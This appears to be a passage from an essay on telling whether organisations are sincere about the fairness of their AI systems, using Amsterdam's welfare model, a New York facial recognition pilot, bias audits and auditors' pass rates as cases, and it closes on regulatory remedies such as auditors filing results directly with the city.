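| A project stopped or delayed because it missed a criterion | Strong evidence of sincerity, if stopping cost something |
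| A known serious fault with no money, deadline or person assigned to fix it | Strong evidence of insincerity, especially if it continues for years |

A company that stays silent about its system's weaknesses deserves a low rating for it. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain that documenting those weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue the company a list of them, while a company that never looked has nothing to hand over. A sincere company may therefore publish less than its critics expect.

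By these standards, Amsterdam was sincere about its welfare model, since it shared its results with journalists and gave up an expensive project. The New York transport authority that continued with facial recognition after its pilot had failed looks much worse, although that judgment depends on what else it had been told about the technology. An employer that paid for a bias audit and hid the result is harder to classify. It may have wanted to know whether its tool was biased, then hidden the result on its lawyers' advice. What it did with the tool afterwards would be better evidence of its motives, but the public usually can't see that.

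Results from many organisations can reveal problems that no single case would show. The results of New York's early audits were nearly all good, which suggests that some employers withheld bad ones, though nobody can say which employers did. Similarly, an auditor who has examined dozens of tools and never failed one has either happened to get only clients with good tools or is not really testing the tools.

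The right remedy depends on whether an organisation sincerely tried to comply. One that tried and failed needs better tests, more money or different expertise, while an insincere one needs somebody with the power to compel it. A regulator can avoid some of the guesswork about sincerity by designing rules that work for both. New York could, for instance, require auditors to file each result with the city as soon as they finish, before the employer decides whether to post it.
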